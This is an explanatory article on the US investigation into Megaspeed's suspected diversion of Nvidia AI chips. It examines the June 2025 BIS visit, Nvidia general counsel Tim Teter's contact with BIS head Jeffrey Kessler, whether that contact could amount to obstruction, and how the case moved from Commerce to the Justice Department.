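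The request had to include indirect sales because Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips to server makers. Teter said Nvidia would often know who a server maker's customer was, though "not 100 per cent", and might not know who bought from that customer. If a trading company bought servers from Dell and resold them to Megaspeed, for example, Nvidia might have had no record naming Megaspeed. Investigators would need the server maker's records to learn which server a chip went into and who bought it, and the trading company's records to learn where it went next.

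Nvidia's answer to Commerce may have had a large gap of this kind. Bloomberg later found that Nvidia's count of its partners' sales was missing 50,000 chips, more than a third of what Megaspeed imported.

Server makers' records can also be unreliable as proof of where a server went. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people tied to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. One of the three has pleaded guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). Those charges are separate from the Megaspeed investigation.

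The request came just as Megaspeed was finishing its buying spree, so some of the hardware may still have been on order or in transit. Records from May 2025 also could not cover later purchases, such as the 17,544 GB300 chips that reached Malaysia that November.

### The visit of 24 June 2025

BIS agents visited Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, with Alice Huang present. Singapore's police and customs service had been investigating the company since February over suspected false declarations in server purchases. The police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport.

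The two governments describe the visit differently. The US departments call it an "enforcement action" that BIS carried out "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials". The Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a "voluntary" American check and presents the police interview as part of Singapore's own investigation. It points out that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Both have reasons for their wording, since US officials want to look tough on smugglers and Singapore does not want to seem to be working for American law enforcement.

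"Voluntary" probably describes the legal position better, because BIS agents have no power to search a company's premises in Singapore and Megaspeed could have turned them away. Refusing would have been risky, though, because BIS can put a company on its Unverified List if it cannot confirm that the company is a legitimate buyer. Being listed makes it harder for a company to obtain American goods.

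The visit took place in Singapore, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a report on the joint statement. The servers that the Singapore police were investigating had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, and Megaspeed's known data centres are in Malaysia, so the agents would probably have seen few of the servers, if any. At the Singapore premises, they could have confirmed that the company had an office and staff, and asked for purchase orders, leases and lists of equipment.

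Megaspeed has said BIS was among the bodies that inspected its sites over six months in 2025, which could mean American officials also went to Malaysia. BIS has not described any such visit.

The interview with Alice Huang may have been more useful than the tour of the premises. She could have told the agents who owned Megaspeed, who made its decisions and who its customers were. Her answers could have helped the agents determine whether the headquarters rule applied to Megaspeed and whether its managers understood the export rules.

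BIS rules forbid false statements to its investigators, but the agents would still have to discover that a statement made in an interview was false. The Singapore police concluded that Alice Huang had knowingly played down her role at Megaspeed when they questioned her. If she told BIS the same story, the agents would have needed company documents or other witnesses to correct it. Neither government has said what she told US investigators.

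Neither government has said what the check found. The investigation continued afterwards, so the agents evidently did not think the check had cleared the company. They may have found something incriminating, or the visit may have been inconclusive. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US authorities, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

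### How inspectors look for missing chips

To find out whether servers are missing, inspectors need to take a list of what the company received to the place where the servers are supposed to be. Counting racks, the tall cabinets that hold servers, is the easiest approach, but racks can hold different numbers of servers. It is also hard to tell from the aisle whether a server contains Blackwell chips, older chips or none. In a shared data centre, the rack might belong to another tenant.

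Matching serial numbers is much better evidence because it ties a particular machine to a particular sale. But someone could move a label from one server to another, so switching the server on and reading the identifiers from its chips is better still. Inspectors can't do this with servers that are still in crates.

To find out whether servers are missing, investigators need to pick serial numbers from the sales records and ask to see those machines. If they instead start with the servers in front of them and look up those serial numbers in the records, every one may match even if others are missing.

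With that method, inspectors can detect a large diversion by checking a small number of chips. Suppose that 10% of a company's chips are missing and inspectors ask to see 30, chosen at random. The chance that all 30 are present is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If a third of the chips are missing, the chance is a few in a million. Small diversions are far harder to detect. If 50 of 136,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 8,000 to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the missing chips.

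These calculations hold only if the list is complete and the company can produce whichever machines the inspectors choose. If the chips are in several data centres, inspectors have to visit them all at about the same time so that the company can't move servers between them. A voluntary visit usually requires an appointment, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare. Even a perfect match does not show where the chips will be a month later.

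A check in June 2025 would also have been hard to interpret. Megaspeed had bought most of its hardware only weeks earlier, so a warehouse full of unopened crates would not have been suspicious in itself.

### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia first reviewed Megaspeed in 2023, when the company applied to become a customer. An aide to the House committees told Teter that Megaspeed had passed to an apparent shell company days before the review and had no reported revenue. Teter replied that "the diligence process did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times. That is hard to understand, because BIS's list of red flags includes a customer with little or no business background, and a company with no reported revenue fits that description. Teter said he had not personally taken part in the review.

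In 2025 Nvidia sent staff to Megaspeed's data centres. Unlike the BIS agents in Singapore, they could see the servers. But Teter testified that at one Malaysian facility they could not "open crates and the like", because Megaspeed said the Malaysian government was conducting an inspection there. He said this led him to block further sales to Megaspeed in October 2025.

Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia has since reinstated as chief executive, also told the Senate that Megaspeed had resisted inspections, but he said supplies ended in June, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). He is a weak witness on this point because two days earlier he had told House investigators that he did not recall or know why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed or what due diligence it had done, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's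 *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter, who gave the order himself, was certain that the date was October.

The crates offer some support for Nvidia's explanation that the chips missing from the data centres were in storage, but nobody can confirm what is in a crate without opening it. If Teter's date is right, Megaspeed refused Nvidia full access only a few weeks before Nvidia told Bloomberg that its visits had confirmed the chips were "where they are supposed to be". Nvidia's staff may have returned and opened the crates in the meantime, or the assurance may have been based on visits to other sites.

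Teter's testimony was more cautious than that assurance. According to Inquisitr, he said Nvidia's team had not physically verified every chip and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. He also indicated that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Fifty chips would be worth a little over $2 million at the price Megaspeed paid for its GB300s. That is a tiny share of its purchases, and clerical errors could easily explain a few missing chips in a stock of this size. It would still be serious if someone had sent them to China.

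Nvidia can't make up for these gaps by tracking the chips remotely. Teter told lawmakers that the chips have no built-in tracking mechanism and compared them to laptops and Toyota trucks, whose makers don't know where every one is. Nvidia is introducing a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence. More than 100,000 chips are enrolled so far, while Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000. Teter said the system is also poorly suited to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

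Nvidia gave US officials inventory details from its visits, so some of what the government knew about the Malaysian sites came from a supplier with an interest in the outcome.

### The case in August 2025

Commerce agents were still working on the case when Teter emailed them in August 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker's summary of what unnamed sources told the Times. Teter's sworn testimony supports this. He said BIS enforcement officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an "ongoing investigation", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

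The joint statement does not mention August. It goes directly from the June visit to the Justice Department taking the lead in a criminal investigation, which makes it sound as if Commerce had finished its part. The Times's sources say agents were still pursuing the case and later had to stop. Both accounts can be true, because the visit may have been Commerce's last major step even though it had planned more.

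The agents had asked for Nvidia's records, but they also needed records from the server makers and any intermediaries, and someone had to check serial numbers against the machines in Malaysia. The US government has not said whether its agents had done any of this additional work by August. Neither the joint statement nor the Times's sources claim that the agents had traced any Megaspeed chips to China.

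## What Nvidia's contact with Commerce consisted of

Nvidia does not dispute that Tim Teter, its general counsel, contacted the Commerce Department about Megaspeed in 2025. The disagreement is over what he wanted, what Jeffrey Kessler had told him and whether any of it was improper. According to press reports, Teter phoned Kessler and later emailed the agents on the case. The agents also received a short reply from Kessler and two restrictive orders. Commerce has not said who gave the orders.

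### The phone call

Teter phoned Kessler, the head of BIS, some weeks before the agents received the first order, according to YAC News. The date is not public, but the call probably came before Teter's August 2025 emails, because he wrote in them that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to approach the agents. Kessler could, however, have given that permission in another conversation or to someone else at Nvidia.

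Some of the evidence for the call may come from a newsroom other than The New York Times. YAC News cites an article on Yahoo Finance for the call, and the Times report, as carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, for the emails. It also cites the Yahoo article for statements from Nvidia and a BIS spokesman, which suggests that a second newsroom did some of its own reporting. Both newsrooms may still have relied on the same officials.

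What the two men said is unknown. Kessler had other reasons to talk to Nvidia, since BIS licenses its exports. That summer the company wanted licences to resume selling its H20 chip in China, and in August it agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. A call about licences in which Teter briefly mentioned Megaspeed would be much less troubling than one he made to discuss the investigation.

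### The emails and Kessler's reply

The Times report, as excerpted on Slashdot, describes Teter's August message as "seeking information about the inquiry into Megaspeed". Stanciuc's summary of the report says the agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. An unnamed Commerce official told the Times that Kessler replied that they should keep handling the case strictly by the book.

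Teter's exact wording matters. If he wrote that Kessler had said Nvidia could get in touch, he left the agents free to decide how to respond, but if he wrote that Kessler had approved a briefing, he was telling them that their superior had already decided. The Times's paraphrase, that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to "reach out", is closer to the first version. The agents refused, so they evidently thought they could.

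Kessler's reply does not show whether he had given permission. He may have given it and then changed his mind when the agents sent him the emails. He may have said something polite and vague, such as that Nvidia was welcome to talk to his staff, which Teter took as approval. Or he may have agreed only that Nvidia could offer information. A careful official would write "by the book" in any of these situations, and Kessler would have known by then that the exchange might become public.

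### The two orders to the agents

YAC News reports that the first order required agents to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and that a separate order barred them from naming Megaspeed in communications outside the department. It says Commerce has not explained who issued the first order, on what authority, or whether either order affected the investigation. Kessler did not respond to reporters' questions about the first order.

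The orders could have hampered the agents more than Teter's emails did. An agent who wanted a serial number from Nvidia would have had to ask Kessler first, so Kessler would have learned what the agents were looking for and could have refused. The ban on naming Megaspeed could have hampered them even more, because they needed records of sales to Megaspeed from server makers such as Dell, and those would have been hard to request without naming it. They could have asked for all sales to Singapore and Malaysia instead, but would have had to sort through far more records.

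Both orders could also have had ordinary reasons. Agencies often route contact with an important company through one office, especially when they are negotiating with it on other matters. Investigators also try not to reveal whom they are investigating, though by August 2025 Megaspeed and Nvidia both knew about the investigation.

The first order may have had little to do with Teter's call. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of Commerce investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped in 2025. According to CBS, investigators were so frustrated by interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. If senior officials were restraining chip investigations in general, an order covering all contact with Nvidia would fit. The order about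 Megaspeed's name is harder to explain as a general policy.

### Which came first

It is unclear whether the agents received the first order before or after Teter's emails. The phrase "weeks after" the call allows either.

If the order came first, the agents were following it when they forwarded the emails to Kessler. Teter's mention of Kessler would also be easier to explain, because a lawyer who knew that Kessler approved contacts would want to say he had approval. But it would mean that someone gave Kessler that role soon after a private call from Nvidia, before the agents had any emails to complain about.

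If the emails came first, the order may have been a response to them. Kessler or another official might have wanted to stop Nvidia from approaching the agents directly, which would have protected the investigation. An official annoyed that the agents had turned Nvidia down could also have given the same order. Commerce could show which came first by publishing the date of the order.

### Nvidia's explanation

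Nvidia said Teter contacted Commerce to provide information, understand regulatory requirements and help stop illegal transshipment (sending goods on through a third country). John Rizzo, who runs Nvidia's public policy communications, said the company consulted officials to answer their questions.

Commerce had asked Nvidia for sales records in May, so it would be normal for the company to follow up. But agents who had asked Nvidia questions would usually welcome a meeting with its general counsel, and these agents declined one. The Times also describes the email as seeking information from the investigators, not providing it. The two accounts are compatible if Teter offered help and asked about the investigation in the same message, as lawyers often do.

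The part about regulatory requirements is plausible. Nvidia could not lawfully supply a customer it knew to be diverting chips, so it had good reason to ask whether it could still deal with Megaspeed's affiliates or service chips it had already supplied. But it did not need to learn anything about the evidence to get an answer, and companies can formally put such questions to BIS by requesting an advisory opinion.

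### Commerce's explanation

A BIS spokesman said the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. An unnamed Commerce official said Kessler had not directed the agents to share information with Nvidia.

That last point, if true, would mean Kessler did not order the agents to give Teter what he wanted, but it would not show whether Kessler himself told Teter anything about the case during their call. The level of enforcement across the bureau is weak evidence about one investigation, and the CBS report contradicts the claim for Nvidia chips.

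### Contact, pressure and obstruction

Headlines called Nvidia's conduct an "intervention", a word that could describe anything from a polite enquiry to a crime. A company can deal with the government in at least four ways when its customer is under investigation, and the law treats them very differently.

The most routine kind of contact is a company answering investigators' request for records or an explanation. The investigators decide what to ask, and the company often has little choice about responding.

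A company can also argue its position without being asked. Its lawyers might request a meeting or send a letter explaining why they think its sales were lawful. This is normal legal work. Investigators sometimes learn something from it, and can ignore it otherwise.

Taking the matter to the investigators' superior is usually lawful too, and it can be justified when an agent has misread a rule or behaved badly. Defence lawyers regularly ask a prosecutor's supervisor to reconsider a decision. But a superior controls the agents' assignments and promotions, so even a mild question from above can feel like an instruction. Such an appeal becomes pressure when someone uses that authority to push investigators towards a decision they would not have made on the evidence.

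Criminal obstruction means interfering with a proceeding, or trying to, corruptly or by threats or force. Even heavy pressure on an agency does not always meet that definition. The crime also does not require contact with a senior official, since lying to a junior agent can be enough.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

The federal statute that best fits contact with an agency is 18 U.S.C. 1505, which carries up to five years in prison in most cases. To convict someone of corruptly obstructing the Commerce investigation, prosecutors would have to prove that:

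1. a proceeding was pending before a federal department or agency;
2. the person knew about it;
3. the person influenced, obstructed or impeded the proper administration of the law in that proceeding, or endeavoured to;
4. the person acted corruptly.

Commerce's Megaspeed investigation probably counts as a "proceeding", though not every investigation does. A federal appeals court decided in 1994 that an inspector general's investigation was a proceeding, partly because the inspector general could issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony. Commerce can do both in export cases. A defence lawyer could instead compare the BIS agents to the FBI, because a trial court decided in 1981 that an FBI investigation was not a proceeding.

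Knowledge would be easy to prove here, since Teter wrote to the agents about the case. The statute covers an "endeavour", so it could apply even if the contact had no effect on where the case went.

Corrupt intent is the difficult element. Congress defined "corruptly" for this statute in 1996, after an appeals court had found the word too vague to support a conviction for lying to Congress. It means acting with an improper purpose, "personally or by influencing another", and includes making misleading statements and withholding or destroying information. Wanting investigators to reach a favourable decision is not improper in itself, since defence lawyers legitimately seek the same outcome for their clients. A neighbouring provision, section 1515(c), also protects lawyers who provide lawful, good-faith legal representation.

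Evidence of purpose would most likely be in Nvidia's internal messages. Prosecutors would have a hard time obtaining many of Teter's because he was the company's lawyer, and attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice. Nvidia could waive the privilege, or a judge could set it aside for particular messages if prosecutors showed that someone had used the lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud.

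Other obstruction laws fit the reported facts less well. Section 1519 makes it a crime to falsify or destroy records to impede a federal investigation. Section 1512(c) covers tampering with evidence for an official proceeding, and the Supreme Court read it narrowly in 2024. Nobody has publicly accused Teter of destroying or falsifying anything.

### How different facts would change the answer

If Megaspeed's lawyer had sent the same email, that alone would not have made it a crime, since lawyers for people under investigation often ask what investigators want and whether their client faces charges. The agents would probably have been even more alarmed that the subject of their case had access to the head of BIS. But they would at least have known who was receiving any information they shared, whereas they could not have been sure whether a briefing to Nvidia would reach Megaspeed.

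A subpoena would have made it clearer that a proceeding was under way, but Teter's email came in a similar situation, about three months after Commerce had asked Nvidia for records it had a duty to produce. Lawyers often contact the government after a subpoena to narrow it or ask for more time. Asking Kessler to withdraw a subpoena because the documents were damaging would be much more suspicious. The published accounts don't describe Teter making such a request.

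If Teter had left out Kessler's name, there might have been no story, because the claim of permission alarmed the agents. The name could have made them feel they had to cooperate, but they also learned from it that Nvidia had already spoken to their superior. A lawyer who wanted to apply pressure secretly would have done better to leave the name out and let Kessler speak to the agents himself.

A request to drop the case would have been clear evidence that Nvidia wanted to change the outcome, and making it to Kessler would have been an attempt to pressure the agents. But lawyers are allowed to argue that the government should close a case. The request would have been obstruction if, for example, Teter had knowingly supported it with false sales figures. If he had offered Kessler something of value in return, prosecutors would probably have charged bribery as well.

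The purpose of the email could matter more than any of these changes. If someone at Nvidia wanted details of the investigation so that Megaspeed could move chips or prepare false answers, even a polite email that didn't mention Kessler could be part of an obstruction.

### Nvidia as witness and seller

Nvidia was a witness in the Megaspeed case because it had sales records, but it had also profited from the sales. If chips had gone to China, investigators would want to know whether Nvidia had ignored warning signs, so it could have become a subject of the investigation.

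Investigators usually avoid telling a witness what other evidence they have. A witness that knows which shipments investigators are asking about can adjust its answers, perhaps unintentionally, and a seller can work out which of its own decisions it may have to defend. If Nvidia had learned how many chips the agents thought were missing before giving its inventory figures for the Malaysian data centres, those figures would have been harder to treat as independent evidence.

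Nvidia's lawyer told an official at the White House that Alice Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out and that Nvidia had cut the company off, according to Stanciuc. Both claims suited Nvidia. The Singapore police later found that Huang had knowingly played down her role, so an official who accepted the lawyer's description would have underestimated her. The lawyer may have believed this description of Huang, but officials had good reason to check anything Nvidia told them about its customer.

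### Why some officials feared taint

Some people who spoke to the Times thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and could taint the case. The Slashdot extract does not identify the procedure. In criminal law, "taint" often refers to evidence that investigators obtained unlawfully, which a judge may exclude. Teter's contact would not have had that effect, because a phone call in July would not make a sales record that Nvidia produced in June any less genuine.

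The more realistic danger is that the contact would help the defence at trial. Prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours it, including evidence that a witness may be biased. If an Nvidia employee testified about Megaspeed's purchases, the defence could ask what Nvidia's general counsel had discussed with the head of BIS. It could suggest to the jury that officials had spared a powerful American company and blamed its customer. Even if wrong, this suggestion could create doubt, especially about whether Megaspeed's managers had acted wilfully.

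Kessler and the agents could have become witnesses too. The Times's sources said his discussions with Nvidia might become the subject of a separate inquiry. The agents would then be working for a man whose conduct they might have to describe under oath. They would look obedient to him if they went easy on Nvidia, but if they pursued it hard, the company could say they were trying to prove their independence.

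These fears do not depend on Kessler having done anything corrupt. Some of the officials who were worried about his conduct said he had opened himself to accusations of undue influence "perhaps inadvertently". An honest but careless conversation could create most of the same problems at trial as a corrupt one, because the defence would only need to raise questions about it.

### Where the known facts fit

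If the Times described Teter's emails correctly, he went beyond answering a request by asking about the investigation and using Kessler's name to support his approach. Together with the phone call, this is consistent with going over the investigators' heads, provided that he and Kessler discussed Megaspeed. If Teter called about something else and Kessler only told him whom to contact, the emails were closer to an ordinary attempt to open a conversation, though it was unwise to mention the investigators' boss.

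The evidence that the agents were pressured is stronger than the evidence that Nvidia asked for it. Someone at Commerce restricted the agents' contact with Nvidia and their use of Megaspeed's name. But there is no public evidence that Teter requested either order, and a supervisor trying to accommodate a company can go further than the company intended.

The known facts fall well short of obstruction. Asking investigators for information is different from trying to impede them, and no published account shows that Teter had a corrupt purpose. The statute also applies to officials, so a similar question arises about whoever issued the orders, but supervisors are normally entitled to control how agents deal with outside companies. Attorney General Todd Blanche has denied that the Justice Department is investigating Lutnick over Nvidia export controls, according to EconoTimes.

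Alice Huang's part in the contact could change this assessment. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that questioned Teter say Nvidia engaged with the US government in response to her request for information about Singapore's investigation. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, when they asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted the engagement as a favour to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

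A favour of this kind would weaken Nvidia's claim that it was simply trying to help the authorities, but it might not be a crime. Alice Huang was asking about the Singaporean case, and she could have wanted to know her legal position without planning to hide anything. Jensen Huang says he gave her nothing confidential. Prosecutors would need evidence that someone sought the information to help her or Megaspeed defeat the American investigation. That person could be guilty even if Teter, who made the call and sent the emails, knew nothing of the plan, because the definition of "corruptly" includes influencing another person.

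## What changes when a case moves to the Justice Department

The move put the Megaspeed investigation under officials who can ask a court to send people to prison. It also reduced Jeffrey Kessler's power over the outcome, because as head of BIS he has the final say in administrative cases. The government did not drop the investigation, though some press accounts give that impression.

### Paused, halted, transferred or led

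The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work, according to Stanciuc's summary of the Times report. During a pause, Commerce agents stop issuing subpoenas and interviewing witnesses, but they keep the file and can resume later. A company in Megaspeed's position gets some months of relief from the inquiry but no legal protection. The deadline for bringing charges stays the same unless the company agrees to extend it.

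According to an extract on Slashdot, the Times wrote that the agents' work came to a "sudden halt". That describes what the agents experienced, and could mean the case was paused or ended. If nobody else took over promptly, evidence would have become harder to gather. Megaspeed imported another 17,544 chips in November 2025, and by February 2026 another company had taken over its space at its largest known site. Inspectors might have been able to match serial numbers there in September 2025, but they could not six months later.

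A transfer makes the Justice Department responsible for the case. Its prosecutors would receive Nvidia's sales records, the notes of the interview with Alice Huang and whatever else the agents had collected. The agents might or might not keep working on the case. Some might have welcomed the transfer, because CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a former official as saying that cases "died inside Commerce". After a transfer, Megaspeed's managers could face prison.

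In the joint statement, published by the US Department of Justice, the departments wrote that Justice "took the lead role in the criminal investigation". A lead role usually means others are involved, and the two departments say they are still working together. The wording leaves open whether Commerce had already opened a criminal investigation. It could have, because BIS's special agents investigate crimes as well as administrative violations.

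Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Howard Lutnick that Commerce had suspended its administrative inquiry after Justice requested the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). If she is right, the civil side of the case stopped and prosecutors continued the criminal side, which would fit all four descriptions. But her account is close to the one that EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) took from the Times, so she may not have had a separate source.

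### Administrative and criminal cases compared

BIS opens an administrative case by sending the company a charging letter. Most companies settle. If a company contests the charges, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision, which the under secretary can affirm, change or reject. Kessler could therefore have judged a case in which his own dealings with Nvidia were an issue, unless he stepped aside.

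In a criminal case, prosecutors from the Justice Department's National Security Division usually work with a local US attorney's office. They present evidence to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must find probable cause before it can issue an indictment. A trial jury must be unanimous to convict, and a judge sets the sentence.

| | Administrative case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
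| Who brings it | BIS | Justice Department prosecutors |
| Who decides | The under secretary, after an administrative law judge's recommendation | A jury decides guilt and a judge the sentence |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| State of mind | Often irrelevant | Wilful violation |
| Main tools | Administrative subpoenas, inspection of records, end-use checks, detention of shipments | Grand jury subpoenas, search warrants, arrests, plea deals, requests to foreign governments |
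| Time limit | Five years | Five years, plus up to three while waiting for foreign evidence |
| Maximum fine per violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is greater |
| Other penalties | Loss of export rights | Up to 20 years in prison, forfeiture |

The same evidence could produce different results under the two standards of proof. Suppose investigators traced a rack of Blackwell chips from Megaspeed's warehouse to Shanghai but could not identify who ordered the shipment. BIS might well win an administrative case against the company, but prosecutors would have trouble convicting any particular manager, since they would need to prove that the manager took part and knew it was unlawful.

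The two departments' tools overlap more than the table suggests. BIS can already compel documents and sworn testimony. Its agents can also carry out search warrants and make arrests, but only a judge can issue a warrant, and agents normally need a prosecutor's approval to ask for one. Prosecutors mainly add secrecy and bargaining power. They, their agents and the jurors may not disclose what happens before a grand jury, though witnesses may talk about their own testimony. Prosecutors can also offer a lower-level participant immunity or a lighter charge in return for testimony against others, which is often how they prove what a company's managers knew.

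Moving the case to the Justice Department helps less with evidence abroad, because an American search warrant has no force in a Malaysian data centre. Prosecutors can ask Malaysia for help under a 2006 treaty and Singapore for help under Singapore's legal-assistance law, but Singapore can refuse if the conduct would not be a crime there. Breaking American export controls is generally not a crime in Singapore, though lying to a server supplier might be.

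The deadline for bringing charges is not yet close. For an unlawful shipment in June 2024, when Megaspeed's known spending began, the ordinary deadline would be June 2029. In 2024, Congress extended the limit to ten years for violations of many sanctions laws, but not for violations of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers the chip rules.

### The penalties for a $100 million sale

Suppose a company sells $100 million worth of servers to a buyer in Shanghai without a licence. The nearly 400 servers that the Times traced to firms connected with Alice Huang would be worth about that much if each held eight chips at the average price Megaspeed paid.

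If BIS treats the sale as one violation, it can fine the company up to $200 million, twice the value of the transaction. The fixed maximum of $374,474, adjusted for inflation in 2025, applies only to sales worth less than about $187,000. A $200 million fine would equal about two-thirds of Megaspeed's 2024 revenue.

The Export Control Reform Act sets a much lower limit on the criminal fine, $1 million. A general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571(d), lets a judge impose a higher fine, up to twice the gross gain or loss from the crime. If the seller had paid $80 million for the servers and sold them for $100 million, its profit would be $20 million and the maximum fine $40 million. But the law does not define "gross gain", so prosecutors could argue that the seller gained the full $100 million, which would raise the maximum to $200 million. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme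 Court held that a jury must find the facts that raise the maximum criminal fine. A court can also order the seller to forfeit property connected with the crime.

Splitting the sale changes the criminal figures more than the civil ones. If the servers went in ten shipments of $10 million each, BIS's civil penalty limit would still total $200 million. But the basic criminal fine could reach $10 million in total, and each shipment could carry its own maximum prison sentence of 20 years.

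Judges rarely impose sentences near those maximums. The advisory federal sentencing guidelines start at about five to six and a half years in prison for a first offender who evades "national security controls", and at 15 to 21 months for other export violations. The regulations formally justify the licence requirement for AI chips on grounds of "regional stability", so a defence lawyer could argue for the lower range. A guilty plea usually shortens the sentence.

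An administrative case can cost a company more than a criminal one, but a criminal case is far more serious for the people who run the company, because they can be imprisoned. Megaspeed has no known assets in the United States, so it might not pay a fine. A loss of export rights would be harder to ignore, because its business depends on American-controlled chips.

### How the two kinds of case run side by side

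American law lets the government pursue civil and criminal cases over the same conduct. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to charge bankers whom a regulator had already penalised, because the constitutional ban on double jeopardy applies only to repeated criminal punishment. Companies often settle both cases at once. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty over sales to a Chinese military university and settled with BIS at the same time. The total was more than $140 million, after each department credited part of the other's penalty.

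Investigators can also share evidence, within limits. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), prosecutors convicted executives partly by using answers their company had given to a regulator's written questions in a civil case. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions but indicated that it might have decided differently if the government had brought the civil case solely to collect evidence for the prosecution.

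A federal judge in Alabama applied that reasoning in 2005 to Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had moved his deposition to another city at prosecutors' request without telling him why. The judge excluded his testimony and dismissed the perjury charges based on it.

A defence lawyer might make a similar argument about BIS agents' June 2025 interview with Alice Huang if prosecutors had secretly planned it. The argument would probably be weak because she was a foreigner speaking voluntarily in Singapore, and weaker still if the Justice Department became involved only after the interview, as the joint statement implies.

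Evidence moves less freely from the Justice Department back to Commerce. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Baggot* (1983) that tax officials could not obtain grand jury material for a civil audit. BIS agents who help prosecutors can see such material, but they generally may not use it to build an administrative case. Once a grand jury starts collecting the main documents, BIS may have to obtain them again with its own subpoenas before it can use them. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors recommends considering this early and, where possible, gathering evidence in ways that let the departments share it.

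### Why prosecutors ask an agency to pause

No rule required Commerce to stop its investigation. In *SEC v. Dresser Industries* (1980), a federal appeals court in Washington let the SEC continue investigating a company while a grand jury examined it. The court thought the argument for delaying a regulator's investigation was strongest after an indictment, and Megaspeed had not been indicted.

Prosecutors still have practical reasons to want the BIS case paused. A company that contests BIS charges can demand documents and take testimony from witnesses, which gives it more of the government's evidence, and earlier, than a criminal defendant would get. Its managers might learn most of that evidence before anyone had charged them with a crime.

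Separate interviews can also produce conflicting statements. If a warehouse manager tells a BIS agent that a shipment left in March and later tells the FBI it was May, the defence can use the difference to attack an honest witness's credibility. Prosecutors prefer to have one team ask the questions in an order they have planned. They may also want an agency to wait while they seek a search warrant or try to persuade someone to cooperate. Secrecy mattered less in the Megaspeed case than in most because the company had known about the investigation since at least June 2025.

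An early settlement could also endanger a criminal case. If BIS had agreed on a fine with Megaspeed, the company's lawyers could have told a jury that the government once considered the matter civil. They might also have asked for the settlement to end any criminal investigation, which BIS has no power to promise.

These reasons would apply whether or not Nvidia had contacted anyone, so a request to pause is not unusual in itself. But most of them concern the administrative case, and they do not explain why agents would have to stop helping with the criminal case.

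### Why BIS agents often keep working

Prosecutors usually keep BIS agents on a case because the agents understand export controls, know how to read shipping records and know which buyers to suspect. Prosecutors also need BIS to establish that the chips required a licence and that nobody had obtained one.

A BIS employee may have to explain the policy to a jury. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* describes the upcoming trial of two men accused of conspiring with overseas companies to smuggle chips to China. Trump's willingness to let Nvidia sell some chips there could make the rules look unimportant. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, said prosecutors might need to call a Commerce licensing officer to address this. Megaspeed's managers could make the same argument about the H200, but it would be weaker for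 Blackwell chips, which Trump has refused to approve.

Prosecutors probably did not remove BIS from the Megaspeed case entirely. They could have kept the bureau involved but replaced the agents who received Teter's emails, since those agents might become witnesses. Neither department has said whether the original agents are still on the case or whether the FBI has taken over their work.

### Two accounts of the move

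The joint statement gives no date for the move and omits Nvidia's contact. A reader could easily conclude from it that the June 2025 check produced evidence of a crime and that Commerce then handed the case to prosecutors in the normal way.

According to the Times's unnamed sources, Teter's August emails and the pause came after the check and before the case moved to the Justice Department. YAC News, which relies on the Times for this, also describes the pause and then the takeover as separate steps.

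Both accounts can be true. The departments wrote only that the move came after the check, and a move in October or December 2025 would fit that as well as one in July. The accounts would conflict if the Justice Department had taken the lead before Teter sent his emails. The emails could not then have prompted the move, though his earlier phone call might have.

A transfer after the emails fits the other evidence better. According to Public Trust Tracker, an unnamed Commerce official told the Times that, hours after the agents forwarded Teter's emails, Kessler told them to handle the case strictly by the book. That instruction would be odd if the case had already moved to the Justice Department, but it isn't conclusive, because BIS agents can work on a case that prosecutors lead.

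The departments complained of inaccurate reporting but named no error, so their complaint does not help to choose between the accounts. If Commerce's agents had never stopped work, the departments could have contradicted the Times by saying so. Instead, they wrote that they were working together. That describes the situation in November 2026, and it would be accurate even if the agents had done nothing on the case for months.

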